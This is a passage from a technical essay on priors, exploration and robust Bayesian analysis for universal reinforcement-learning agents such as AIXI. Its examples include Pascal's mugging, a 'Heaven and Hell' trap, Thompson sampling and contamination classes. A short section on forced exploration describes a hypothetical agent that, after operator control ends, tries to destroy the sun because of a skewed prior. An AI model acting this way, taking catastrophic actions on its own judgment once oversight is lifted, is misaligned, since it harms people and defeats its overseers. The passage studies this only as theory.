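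10⁻¹² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁵

which is vastly more than 1/3↑↑↑3. The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* makes a similar argument, and Yudkowsky replies that an agent with limited computing power may be incoherent in this way. Only actually seeing the evidence, he says, should make it reconsider. However, an agent that has already worked out how it would respond has done the relevant computation.

### Objections to counting people

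Hanson's argument treats the agent as a random member of a population, and Alex Mennen has questioned whether agents should make decisions that way. He imagines an agent with 3↑↑↑3 copies, one of whom meets a real mugger who will kill all the others unless that copy pays. If the agent chooses one policy for every copy, it doesn't matter which copy the mugger approaches, so no unlikely coincidence is involved and the penalty does not apply.

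One reply is that ordinary liars are much more common than real muggers. In a world with the same number of copies and no real muggers, a policy of paying would cost an enormous number of copies five dollars each. In *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen answers that there might be a world with (3↑↑↑3)² copies, in which 3↑↑↑3 of them meet real muggers. The defender can then propose an equally large world full of liars, and so on. Mennen compares this to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge.

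He also argues that the penalty uses the wrong rule for reasoning about one's place in the world. Suppose there is a 50% chance that only one person exists and a 50% chance that two do, and everyone can bet on which. If utility is proportional to the number of people who win, everyone should bet on the world with two people at odds of up to 2 to 1, because twice as many people win if they are right. This amounts to favouring worlds with more people in the agent's position, a rule called the self-indication assumption. The leverage penalty instead relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which the agent reasons as if picked at random from the people who actually exist.

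Mennen's argument shows that dividing by N isn't enough if the number of people might be unlimited, but it does not refute Hanson's counting within a world of fixed size. Yudkowsky's combined penalty in effect gives each world a fixed amount of reality and divides it among everything in that world, which makes the sum converge. Mennen grants that, on this view, expected utilities would converge if the value of each individual experience were limited, but he sees little reason to believe that reality comes in fixed amounts.

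Incentives also give the agent a reason to refuse the mugger, even without a penalty on his hypothesis. If the agent pays strangers who offer no evidence, more strangers will come with the same story. Paying a mugger who can tear open the sky does not create the same incentive, because he has no need to lie for five dollars. This difference fits how most people would react to the two muggers. But if the agent gives even a tiny fixed probability to saving 3↑↑↑3 lives, and its utility has no limit, that possibility outweighs any number of later frauds. The argument from incentives therefore works only if something else has already reduced the influence of the mugger's claim.

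### Scepticism from experience and by assumption

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell bases scepticism on experience instead of on counting people. He gives the example of BeerAdvocate, a website that in effect started every beer with ten average reviews of 3.66 stars. A single five-star review would raise a beer's rating to only about 3.8, while a hundred would raise it to about 4.9.

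Karnofsky treats claims about the good an action will do in the same way. Suppose experience gives the agent a bell-shaped prior for the value of its actions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a particular action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' rule weights the prior mean and the estimate by 1 divided by the square of their standard deviations:

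(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1)

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. This adjustment makes larger promises less attractive, whereas the leverage penalty only stops them from being more attractive.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A bell curve gives a value more than ten standard deviations above the mean a probability of less than 1 in 10²³, which is a far harsher penalty than dividing by ten. In the comments on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a bell curve suits the mugging, whether for value or for its logarithm. That seems right, because an agent can learn little from its everyday actions about how often extraordinary opportunities arise. Karnofsky accepts that too strong a prior makes an agent ignore new evidence. In a reply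 to *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, he also denied that his approach rules out every sufficiently high estimate.

The adjustment also depends on the error growing with the claim. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) considers a Pascal who worries about misjudging probabilities. Half the muggers he might meet have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the rest have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. He cannot tell them apart, so whatever his impression of a mugger, the chance averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If a mugger seems to be the more honest kind and offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ happy days, the offer is worth only 0.75 of a day, less than the wallet is worth. If he seems to be the less honest kind and so has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, the offer is worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to pay the mugger he trusts less. Correcting for errors of this kind changes how much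 a mugger must offer, but some offer is always large enough.

The agent in the Heaven and Hell case has no separate estimate of the other action's value that its prior could moderate. Its only estimate is the 0.05 that the prior itself implies.

Defenders of a different response to Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma openly assume scepticism. They want to keep unlimited utility without being reckless, so they choose a prior in which the probability of having a given effect falls in proportion to its size, and the probability of an infinite effect is zero. Philosophers call this response dogmatic, although it is unrelated to Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. The obvious objection is that the agent reasons backwards, rejecting a claim about the world to avoid an inconvenient decision.

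One defence compares the assumption to Occam's razor. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. An agent that started by treating every possible sequence of 100 tosses as equally probable would still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. To learn from experience, it has to favour some sequences, such as simple ones, before it has any evidence. If learning requires one assumption that evidence cannot justify, making decisions may require another.

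However, the two assumptions differ in how easily evidence can overcome them. Occam's razor makes a hypothesis a trillion times less probable if its program is 40 bits longer, but 40 bits of evidence are enough to make up for that. No evidence can raise a prior of zero for infinite effects. Someone who woke up in an afterlife and stayed there for a million years would still have to be certain that it would end.

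## Whether evidence corrects the prior

Even a badly skewed prior is easy to correct if the agent keeps receiving evidence that bears on it. Suppose that in the Heaven and Hell case the agent sees a coin toss every round, whatever it does. The coin has two heads in Heaven and is fair in Hell. The agent is in Heaven, so it always sees heads, a result twice as probable in Heaven as in Hell. The odds start at 19 to 1 against Heaven. Five tosses multiply the odds for Heaven by 2⁵, or 32, which makes them 32 to 19 in its favour. After ten tosses they are about 54 to 1.

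The agent has reason to act even sooner. After two tosses, the probability of Heaven is about 0.17, so trying the other action is worth more than playing safe forever. A patient agent would still watch a few more tosses, since it loses little by waiting and a mistake in Hell is permanent. A far worse prior delays the switch only slightly. If the odds against Heaven were ten billion to 1, 34 tosses would reverse them.

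### What an observer can count on

The limit on the number of mistakes that Solomonoff induction makes has a similar explanation. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Suppose a program generates a sequence of bits, and a forecaster always predicts whichever bit it thinks more probable. Let q be the probability that the forecaster's prior gave to the whole sequence seen so far. Whenever the forecaster gets a bit wrong, it had given the right bit a probability of at most one half, so q falls by at least half. But q can never fall below w, the prior weight of the true program, because that program predicted every bit with certainty. Therefore

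number of mistakes ≤ log₂(1 ÷ w)

A forecaster that gives the truth a weight of 2^(−K) makes at most K mistakes. That is at most four mistakes for a weight of 0.05 and at most 33 for a weight of 10⁻¹⁰.

The proof limits the number of mistakes, but not when they happen. Leike notes that Solomonoff induction's confidence in the next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. If the sequence is partly random, even someone who knows the true probabilities will keep making mistakes. Solomonoff induction will make more, but the expected excess grows no faster than the square root of that person's number of mistakes.

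In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem on what they called the merging of opinions. Suppose one observer knows the true probabilities, and another starts with different ones but gives a positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. As both watch the same data, their probabilities for all future events almost surely converge. Leike applies this to the old puzzle of how anyone could learn that all ravens are black. If they are, an observer whose prior gave the true process any positive weight, however small, will become ever more confident that all future ravens will be black, despite having seen only finitely many.

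### Why an agent can stay wrong

Without the coin, while the agent plays safe, its reward is equally probable in Heaven and in Hell, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1.

This is consistent with the merging theorem, which applies only to predictions of what will happen. The agent correctly predicts a reward of 0.1 in every round and is wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently.

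Economists call this incomplete learning. In 1974 Michael Rothschild analysed a shop that can charge one of two prices and does not know how likely customers are to buy at each. Charging one price gives the shop no information about the other. Rothschild proved that a shop that maximises its expected discounted profit eventually settles on a single price, and has a positive probability of settling on the wrong one. A run of bad luck at the better price is enough to cause this, even without a skewed prior or a hell.

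Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a numerical example in which one action always yields a reward of 0.5, and another yields 0 up to some unknown round and 1 in every round after that. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the second action never yielding a reward and a quarter to it yielding 1 from the start. It spreads the remaining quarter over later starting rounds, with less probability on each successive round. A reward counts for 90% as much as the same reward one round earlier. At the outset, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

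But suppose the agent tries the second action in round 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will never give a reward is now 102 in 103, and any plan that includes another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, counting from the round of that attempt. The agent therefore never tries the action again, even if it starts giving rewards in round 1,000.

Orseau proved that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, and called this the "good enough" effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as an agent that stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. Stopping is sensible in the example from Cohen and colleagues, where the agent's certainty comes partly from failed attempts, but in the Heaven and Hell case the agent is certain enough to stop before it has tried anything.

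Game theorists study a related situation with several players, called a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993. Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs can still be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because it expects the established firm to start a price war. It then never learns whether the price war would have happened. The agent that plays safe in Heaven is in much the same position, with its environment in place of the established firm.

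Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proposed a similar concept, subjective equilibrium, also in 1993. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adapts it to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. If such agents give the truth a positive weight, they come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs. Their beliefs about actions that no one takes can still be false.

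### When a mistake can be undone

Everything so far has assumed that a mistake in Hell is permanent. Suppose instead that Hell gives a reward of 0 only in rounds when the agent takes the other action, and that the agent has n rounds left. It could try the other action once, keep taking it if the reward is 1, and otherwise go back to playing safe. In Heaven this plan earns n. In Hell it earns nothing in the first round and 0.1 in each of the other n − 1. Its expected advantage over playing safe throughout is

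0.05n + 0.95 × 0.1(n − 1) − 0.1n = 0.045n − 0.095

This is −0.005 with two rounds left and 0.04 with three. So an agent with at least three rounds left tries the other action, although its prior is as skewed as before. When Hell is permanent, trying it is not worthwhile, however many rounds are left.

The table shows how the number of rounds grows as the prior gets worse, next to the number of coin tosses an observer would need.

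| Odds against Heaven | Coin tosses that reverse the odds | Rounds left for one trial to be worthwhile, if Hell is not permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 999 to 1 | 10 | 112 |
| 1 million to 1 | 20 | 111,112 |
| 10 billion to 1 | 34 | About 1.1 billion |

If the odds are multiplied by a thousand, the observer needs about ten more tosses, but the agent needs about a thousand times as many rounds. The agent needs so many more because it has to give something up to get evidence and is nearly sure that it will get nothing in return.

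An agent that discounts the future may never find a trial worth the lost reward. Suppose the agent goes on forever, but each round counts for 99% as much as the one before. The current round then makes up 1% of the total, so a failed trial loses 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and a successful one gains 0.9. The trial is worthwhile only if the odds against Heaven are below 900 to 1. With longer odds, the agent plays safe forever, even though it would lose only a single round's reward in Hell. This is why Leike and Hutter's exception for environments without permanent mistakes also requires an agent that looks ever further ahead. Leike points out that a dogmatic prior can trap an agent that looks only a fixed distance ahead, even where every mistake can be undone.

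### Forcing the agent to explore

If the agent will not look for evidence, an operator could force it to. In the 2015 discussion of Armstrong's example, one participant proposed a learning phase in which the operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions. The participant expected all universal priors to lead to the same result after a long enough phase, but granted that a ridiculous prior would need an extremely long one. In the Heaven and Hell case, a single forced round would be enough.

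Wei Dai asked how the operator would know when to stop. Suppose the agent's prior gives a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No safe training can refute this hypothesis, because it fits everything the agent sees during training. Once the operator gives up control, the agent may try to destroy the sun. A skewed prior can therefore make an agent reckless as well as timid, and in this case more exploration would be dangerous.

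Armstrong hoped to find the minimum rate at which an agent should explore. Dai replied that no rate could be right for every prior. For example, two theories of physics might fit all the observations so far, and an experiment might exist that would tell them apart but would destroy the universe if the first is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is. Armstrong still thought it might be easier to choose a rate that works well with ordinary priors than to ensure that a prior leads to the right amount of exploration, though he called this only an impression.

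The running example supports Dai. Suppose the agent takes the other action with 1% probability each round, whatever it believes. In Heaven, it discovers the truth after 100 rounds on average. If it is actually in a permanent Hell, it ruins itself just as quickly, and has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 rounds. Forcing a trial is worthwhile only if the probability of Heaven is above 0.1, so the operator also needs a prior to decide whether to force one. Armstrong's approach is more practical when the operator already knows that mistakes are not permanent, as with an agent that learns video games and can always start again.

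Dai also argued that an agent guaranteed to find the truth whatever its prior would eventually have to try every course of action, including fatal ones. Cohen and colleagues later proved a very similar theorem about asymptotically optimal agents, whose prospects in every computable environment approach the best that anyone could achieve from the same position. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. For any event, such an agent almost surely either causes it or loses any real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, as Cohen and colleagues put it, incapacitated, since an agent that can no longer destroy itself has lost much of its power to act.

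The proof relies on environments that the agent's experience cannot rule out. Suppose the agent has tried something dangerous ten times, with poor results, and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh attempt. In that environment, the agent would fall permanently short of the best policy. To be asymptotically optimal, it therefore has to try an eleventh time, and by the same argument a twelfth, and so on forever. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will.

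One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing a great deal, but he never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have jumped.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments, explores without a fixed rate. In the version that Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, analyse, the agent repeats three steps:

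1. It draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current posterior.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment, for long enough to cover nearly all of the future reward it cares about.
3. It updates its posterior on what it has seen and draws again.

In the Heaven and Hell case, the agent draws Heaven 5% of the time and then takes the other action. If it is in Heaven, it finds out after 20 draws on average, with a 99.4% chance of doing so within 100. Giving Heaven a smaller prior weight lengthens the wait proportionally but can't make it endless. At a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, the average wait is ten billion draws.

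Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the best policy approaches zero in every environment on its list. The list can include every computable environment, and the prior can be arbitrarily skewed as long as it gives the true environment a positive weight. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. The agent could also still make serious mistakes forever, as long as they become less and less likely.

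The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the shortfall is measured from wherever the agent has ended up. In a real, permanent Hell, the agent still draws Heaven 5% of the time, so it almost certainly ruins itself within 100 draws. After that, every action earns 0, so no other agent could do better from there. Leike credits Toby Ord with the summary that, where mistakes can be permanent, an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

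A stricter measure is regret, which is how much less total reward the agent gets than one that knew the environment from the start. Leike and colleagues show that the regret per round of Thompson sampling approaches zero if the effects of past mistakes fade with time and the agent's discounting meets some mild conditions. No agent can guarantee this when mistakes are permanent. If one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent has no clue which is which, its first choice determines all its later reward.

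Thompson sampling can also be wasteful when the prior is good. Leike describes a row of slot machines in which the first pays slightly less than 1, one unknown machine pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With 1,001 machines, 1,000 rounds, and a payout of 0.99 from the first machine, an ordinary Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and earns 10 less than the best machine would have paid. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines on average before it finds the best one, and earns about 500 less.

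Other agents explore when they expect to learn something. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, which is more likely to explore the more information it expects to gain. Its performance almost surely converges to the best possible in every computable environment, provided there is a fixed limit to how far ahead it looks. This kind of exploration still depends on the prior. In the Heaven and Hell case, the agent expects to gain about 0.29 bits from a trial, but if Heaven's weight is 10⁻¹⁰ it expects less than four billionths of a bit, so it would rarely try. It does eventually explore enough, because the expected gain does not shrink while it plays safe. Exploring this way is also dangerous. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* objects that BayesExp, an earlier agent of this type, has to take actions that it expects to be extremely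 dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward.

Kim and Lee (2026) return to the simplest method in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward each action will lead to without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random in a fixed fraction of rounds. With suitable settings, its performance almost surely comes within any chosen margin of the best possible and stays there. AIXI cannot match this because it is deterministic, and no deterministic agent can achieve a margin smaller than a quarter in every environment. However, AIQI needs its hypotheses to include the true probabilities of its own future rewards, which are hard to specify because they depend on how AIQI behaves. If Hell is permanent, AIQI is also certain to take the fatal action eventually, because it never stops acting at random.

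Cohen and colleagues offer a more cautious alternative, an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help, provided that its hypotheses include the mentor's policy and the true environment. This resembles the learning phase from the 2015 discussion, except that the agent decides when to be taught. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's choices, but it is also limited to what those choices reveal. A mentor who sometimes takes the other action will show the agent that it is in Heaven. If the mentor has always taken the safe action, the agent can go on believing in Hell and still meet the guarantee by matching the mentor's 0.1 per round.

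## Testing a decision against many priors

Without something like the coin, the agent in the Heaven and Hell case can't learn where it is unless someone takes the other action, which is fatal in a permanent Hell. But the agent can use robust Bayesian analysis to check its decision without risking anything. It replaces its single prior with a class of priors, works out the best action under each, and sees whether the answer changes. If one action is best under every prior in the class, statisticians call the choice robust. Otherwise, the choice depends on which of those priors the agent started with. According to *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), George Box and Peter Huber seem to have introduced this approach independently.

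### The contamination class

The agent first needs a class of priors to test. A common choice is the contamination class, which Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, define as all priors of the form

(1 − c) × base prior + c × q

The base prior is the prior suspected of error, q is the contamination, and c is how much error the analyst thinks the base prior could contain. In the widest version, q can be any prior. With c = 0.1, the analyst gives the base prior 90% of the weight and can distribute the other 10% in any way.

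The agent's base prior gives Heaven 0.05. Heaven's probability is lowest if the contamination all goes to Hell and highest if it all goes to Heaven:

lowest = (1 − c) × 0.05

highest = (1 − c) × 0.05 + c

The other action is better whenever the probability of Heaven is above 0.1.

| c | Lowest probability of Heaven | Highest probability of Heaven | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.049 | 0.069 | Playing safe looks robust |
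| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0975 | Playing safe looks robust |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.145 | The choice depends on the prior |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.525 | The choice depends on the prior |

An analyst who allows for 5% error approves the wrong action, while one who allows for 10% gets a warning. The result changes when the allowed error c reaches about 0.053, the solution to 0.05 × (1 − c) + c = 0.1.

More generally, if the base prior gives Heaven probability p and the safe action yields a reward of r, the warning appears once c exceeds (r − p) ÷ (1 − p). If the safe action yielded 0.6, playing safe would look robust for any c up to about 0.58, although the agent would still be missing out on 0.4 per round.

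A worse prior only slightly raises the value of c at which the warning appears. If Heaven's probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and the safe action yields 0.1, the warning appears at c ≈ 0.1 instead of 0.053, because the contamination can raise Heaven's probability to about c however low it was before.

The check also works on the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.1 per round from following its policy π. The class includes priors that give weight c to an environment that matches the others as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 1 in every round after the agent deviates from π. The expected reward from deviating is then at least c per round, so the analysis gives a warning for any c above 0.1.

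### What evidence does to the range

The analyst can repeat the calculation after evidence comes in. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, credit Huber (1973) with the exact bounds. For a set of hypotheses A and evidence E, they are equivalent to

lowest = (1 − c) × m × P(A | E) ÷ [(1 − c) × m + c × s(not A)]

highest = [(1 − c) × m × P(A | E) + c × s(A)] ÷ [(1 − c) × m + c × s(A)]

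where

- P(A | E) is the posterior probability of A under the base prior;
- m is the probability that the base prior gave to the evidence;
- s(A) is the highest likelihood of the evidence under any hypothesis in A, and s(not A) is the highest under any hypothesis outside A.

A is least probable when the contamination goes to the hypothesis outside A that best predicted the evidence, and most probable when it goes to the best predictor inside A.

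John started out 97.5% sure that he was ill. Treatment is the better choice for him if his probability of illness is above 0.1. The table uses c = 0.1.

| Negative tests | Lowest probability of illness | Base prior's answer | Highest probability of illness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.878 | 0.975 | 0.978 | Treatment looks robust |
| 1 | 0.274 | 0.672 | 0.696 | Treatment looks robust |
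| 2 | 0.019 | 0.098 | 0.107 | The choice depends on the prior |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | Refusing treatment looks robust |

The range widens after the first test because the result sharply separates priors with a non-negligible probability of health from the rest. By the third test, every prior in the class leads to the right decision.

For the agent that plays safe, m, s(A) and s(not A) are all 1, because its rewards were certain under both Heaven and Hell. The bounds therefore stay at their starting values, (1 − c) × P(A) and (1 − c) × P(A) + c. With c = 0.1, Heaven's probability ranges from 0.045 to 0.145 both before the first round and after a million rounds. So an analyst who gets a warning will keep getting it, and one who chose c = 0.05 will always approve playing safe.

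*Robustness of Decentralized Tests with ε-Contamination Prior* (Gowda and Viswanathan, 1995) gives an engineering example of both kinds of evidence. A control centre uses readings from several sensors to judge whether some quantity is at most 1. With c = 0.1, the prior probability that the quantity is at most 1 ranges from 0.569 to 0.669. If five sensors give an average reading of 3, the range falls to between 0.001 and 0.010. But if the centre learns only whether the average exceeded a threshold of zero, the answer is always yes, and the range stays at 0.569 to 0.669 however many sensors there are.

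Berger and Berliner also consider choosing the prior in the class that made the evidence most probable. With c = 0.1, this would lower John's probability of illness after one negative test from 67% to 27%. This method gives our agent no guidance, because every prior in its class gave its rewards a probability of 1.

Al-Labadi and Evans measure evidence with the relative belief ratio, which is a hypothesis's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. This is a simpler diagnostic and doesn't require choosing a value for c. After one negative test, John's ratio is about 0.69 for illness and 13 for health. Health would have the higher ratio under any prior that ruled out neither possibility. For our agent, both ratios are exactly 1 after a million rounds, so its 0.95 comes entirely from its prior.

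Checking whether the data conflict with the prior is less useful here. Al-Labadi and Evans interpret such a conflict as the truth lying in the tails of the prior, and they show that their inferences are robust when there is no conflict. John's prior gave three negative tests a probability of only about 2%, which might make him suspicious. Our agent has never been surprised, so the check would find no conflict.

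### Priors outside the class

Robust analysis cannot detect that a choice depends on the prior unless the priors it tests include one that would change the choice. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, ambiguity and misspecification. Under ambiguity, the decision maker assumes that one of a set of probabilistic beliefs is correct but does not know which. Under misspecification, the set itself may be wrong.

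Suppose a sensible prior would give Heaven and Hell equal weight. That prior belongs to the agent's contamination class only if c is at least 0.47, so an analyst who chooses c = 0.05 has assumed that the base prior is nearly right. But the warning appears as long as the class includes some prior that gives Heaven more than 0.1, even if it excludes the sensible one.

Another paper, *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026), lets the set of beliefs shrink as the posterior concentrates on one answer and handles misspecification in a separate step. In the Heaven and Hell case, the posterior stays at 0.95 and 0.05, so the evidence would give the agent no reason to shrink the set.

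A warning also does not show that the base prior is wrong. If the agent had excellent grounds for its 0.95 and were in Hell, c = 0.1 would produce the same warning. An agent that responded to every warning by trying the other action would ruin itself in Hell.

### Brittleness

A very wide class of priors can make nearly every conclusion look fragile, even though it might seem the safest choice. Suppose our agent also watches a coin that is fair in both Heaven and Hell, so the tosses give it no evidence about where it is. Let c be only 0.001. Before any tosses, the probability of Heaven ranges from about 0.050 to 0.051.

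The base prior gave the agent's sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million. But if q can be any prior over computable environments, the class includes one that gives weight 0.001 to a Heaven in which the coin was certain to land in that sequence. Updating on the tosses multiplies the odds in favour of this Heaven by about a million, so the highest posterior probability of Heaven is about 0.999. Another prior in the class does the same with a Hell, which makes the lowest about 0.00005, a range so wide that an irrelevant coin has made the analysis almost completely uninformative.

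Statisticians call it dilation when evidence widens the range of probabilities. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) describes an extreme form called brittleness. When an analyst uses independent observations to estimate a feature of an unknown distribution, such as its mean, and the observations are precise enough, arbitrarily small changes to the model can move the estimate almost anywhere within the range that the original model allowed, and more data does not help. A second theorem shows that the range of possible answers is also as wide as it can be when the analyst fixes only finitely many features of the prior.

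In one of their examples, a single observation of ½ is drawn from an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The first model contains distributions with means across that interval, and its estimate of the mean after the observation is ½. The second model is almost identical, except that nearly all its distributions have a very narrow gap around ½, where the probability density is a billionth of its value in the first model. Only the distributions with means close to 1 lack the gap. Observing ½ therefore nearly rules out the distributions with the gap, and the estimate moves close to 1.

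Owhadi and colleagues argue that learning and robustness conflict. In another example, they estimate the chance that an observation is at least ¾, when the prior fixes only the expected mean, at ⅜. They require every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value:

| α | Highest estimate before the data | Highest estimate after the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
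| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

When α is 1, all the hypotheses give the data the same probability, so the estimates are stable but nobody can learn anything from the data. Our agent is in this position as long as it chooses the safe option, so the stability of its 0.95 estimate is no reason to trust it.

In *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* (2013), the main reply to the brittleness results, Wallstrom and Higdon object that the troublesome models are tailored to the data. They generate four data points from a model whose parameter is 0.30, and an ordinary Bayesian analysis estimates it at 0.26. By cutting notches out of most of the distributions at those four points, they can push the estimate close to 1, although a parameter of 0.99 would produce four points that low with a probability of only about 10⁻³⁸. Nobody would know where to cut the notches before seeing the data, or believe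 such a model afterwards.

Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a robust analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out robust Bayesian analysis altogether. They are right about the dependence, which also occurs in Huber's bounds. When John tests negative, the contamination that most lowers his probability of illness puts its weight on health. But health was on his list of hypotheses before the test, and he had an obvious reason to consider it, whereas the only reason to single out a Heaven with that exact sequence of 20 tosses is that the sequence has already occurred.

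Michael Evans makes a related criticism of a companion paper in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*. He points out that the class of priors itself needs a justification, because if it includes priors concentrated on the most extreme answers, the range will obviously be as wide as possible. He adds that real measurements have limited precision, so every statistical problem is finite in practice. Owhadi and colleagues agree that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. But they consider independent observations from one distribution. AIXI also considers environments that dictate a whole sequence of coin tosses, so having only two outcomes per toss does not protect it.

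Stability results also depend on how one measures a change. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. He proves that the distance between two posteriors is at most 2 ÷ m times the distance between the priors, where m is again the probability that the base prior gave to the evidence. This factor is 2 for the agent without a coin, because m is 1, but about two million for the agent that has watched 20 tosses, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

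A few months after Wallstrom and Higdon's reply, the statistician Larry Wasserman wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013) that he thought the challenge was still unanswered. The practical consequence for robust analysis is that the analyst has to restrict the contamination. For example, *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) allows only contaminations with a single peak. For the agent with the coin, requiring every contamination to treat the coin as fair would be enough.

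### Other ways to measure distance

Every prior in a contamination class gives each hypothesis at least 1 − c times its weight in the base prior. A total variation ball, which contains all priors within a given distance of the base prior, is larger because it can include priors that give a hypothesis zero weight. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) includes in its comparison another kind of class, which limits the odds between pairs of events.

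A fourth option uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a prior that gives Heaven q instead of 0.05, it is

q × ln(q ÷ 0.05) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ 0.95)

The next table shows how large each kind of class must be to include a prior that gives Heaven a probability of 0.1, for the original prior and for a far more skewed one.

| Class of priors | Size needed if Heaven starts at 0.05 | Size needed if Heaven starts at 10⁻¹⁰ |
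|---|---|---|
| Contamination | c = 0.053 | c = 0.1 |
| Total variation ball | Distance 0.05 | Distance 0.1 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | Divergence 0.021 | Divergence 1.98 |
| Limits on the odds | Odds may change by a factor of 2.1 | Odds may change by a factor of 1.1 billion |

The first two classes are much better at detecting an extreme skew, because they let a hypothesis gain the same amount of probability however little it had. The other two measure change relative to a hypothesis's existing weight, so they partly preserve the skew. If the base prior gives Heaven a probability of zero, any prior that gives Heaven a positive probability has an infinite divergence from the base prior, so no Kullback–Leibler ball includes it.

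Economists use Kullback–Leibler balls for problems similar to our agent's. For example, data on wages and employment show how the two move together, but many combinations of supply and demand would produce the same pattern. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) split the prior for such a problem into a part that data can update and a part that no amount of data can change. They keep a single prior for the first part and replace the second with a ball of priors around a partly credible benchmark.

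This split also prevents the problem with the coin. If the analyst keeps one prior for the coin and varies only the probability of Heaven given what the coin does, every prior in the class gives the tosses the same probability. The tosses then cannot favor one prior over another, so the range does not change.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) continues this line of work by comparing planning for the worst prior before seeing the data with planning for it afterwards. The two approaches can lead to different decisions.

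Giacomini and colleagues suggest setting the radius of the ball by taking a quantity the researcher knows something about, stating a plausible interval for its mean, and choosing the radius to match that interval. Someone who thought that Heaven's probability could be as high as 0.15 would need a radius of about 0.07, which is enough to produce a warning. An economist can base the interval on studies that used other data. Our agent's prior comes entirely from its programming language, so someone else would have to supply the interval.

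### High weights and low weights

Robust analysis can vary a large probability, whereas a probability threshold can only lower small ones to zero. With c = 0.1, Hell's probability ranges from 0.855 to 0.955, and this uncertainty about the higher weight produces the warning.

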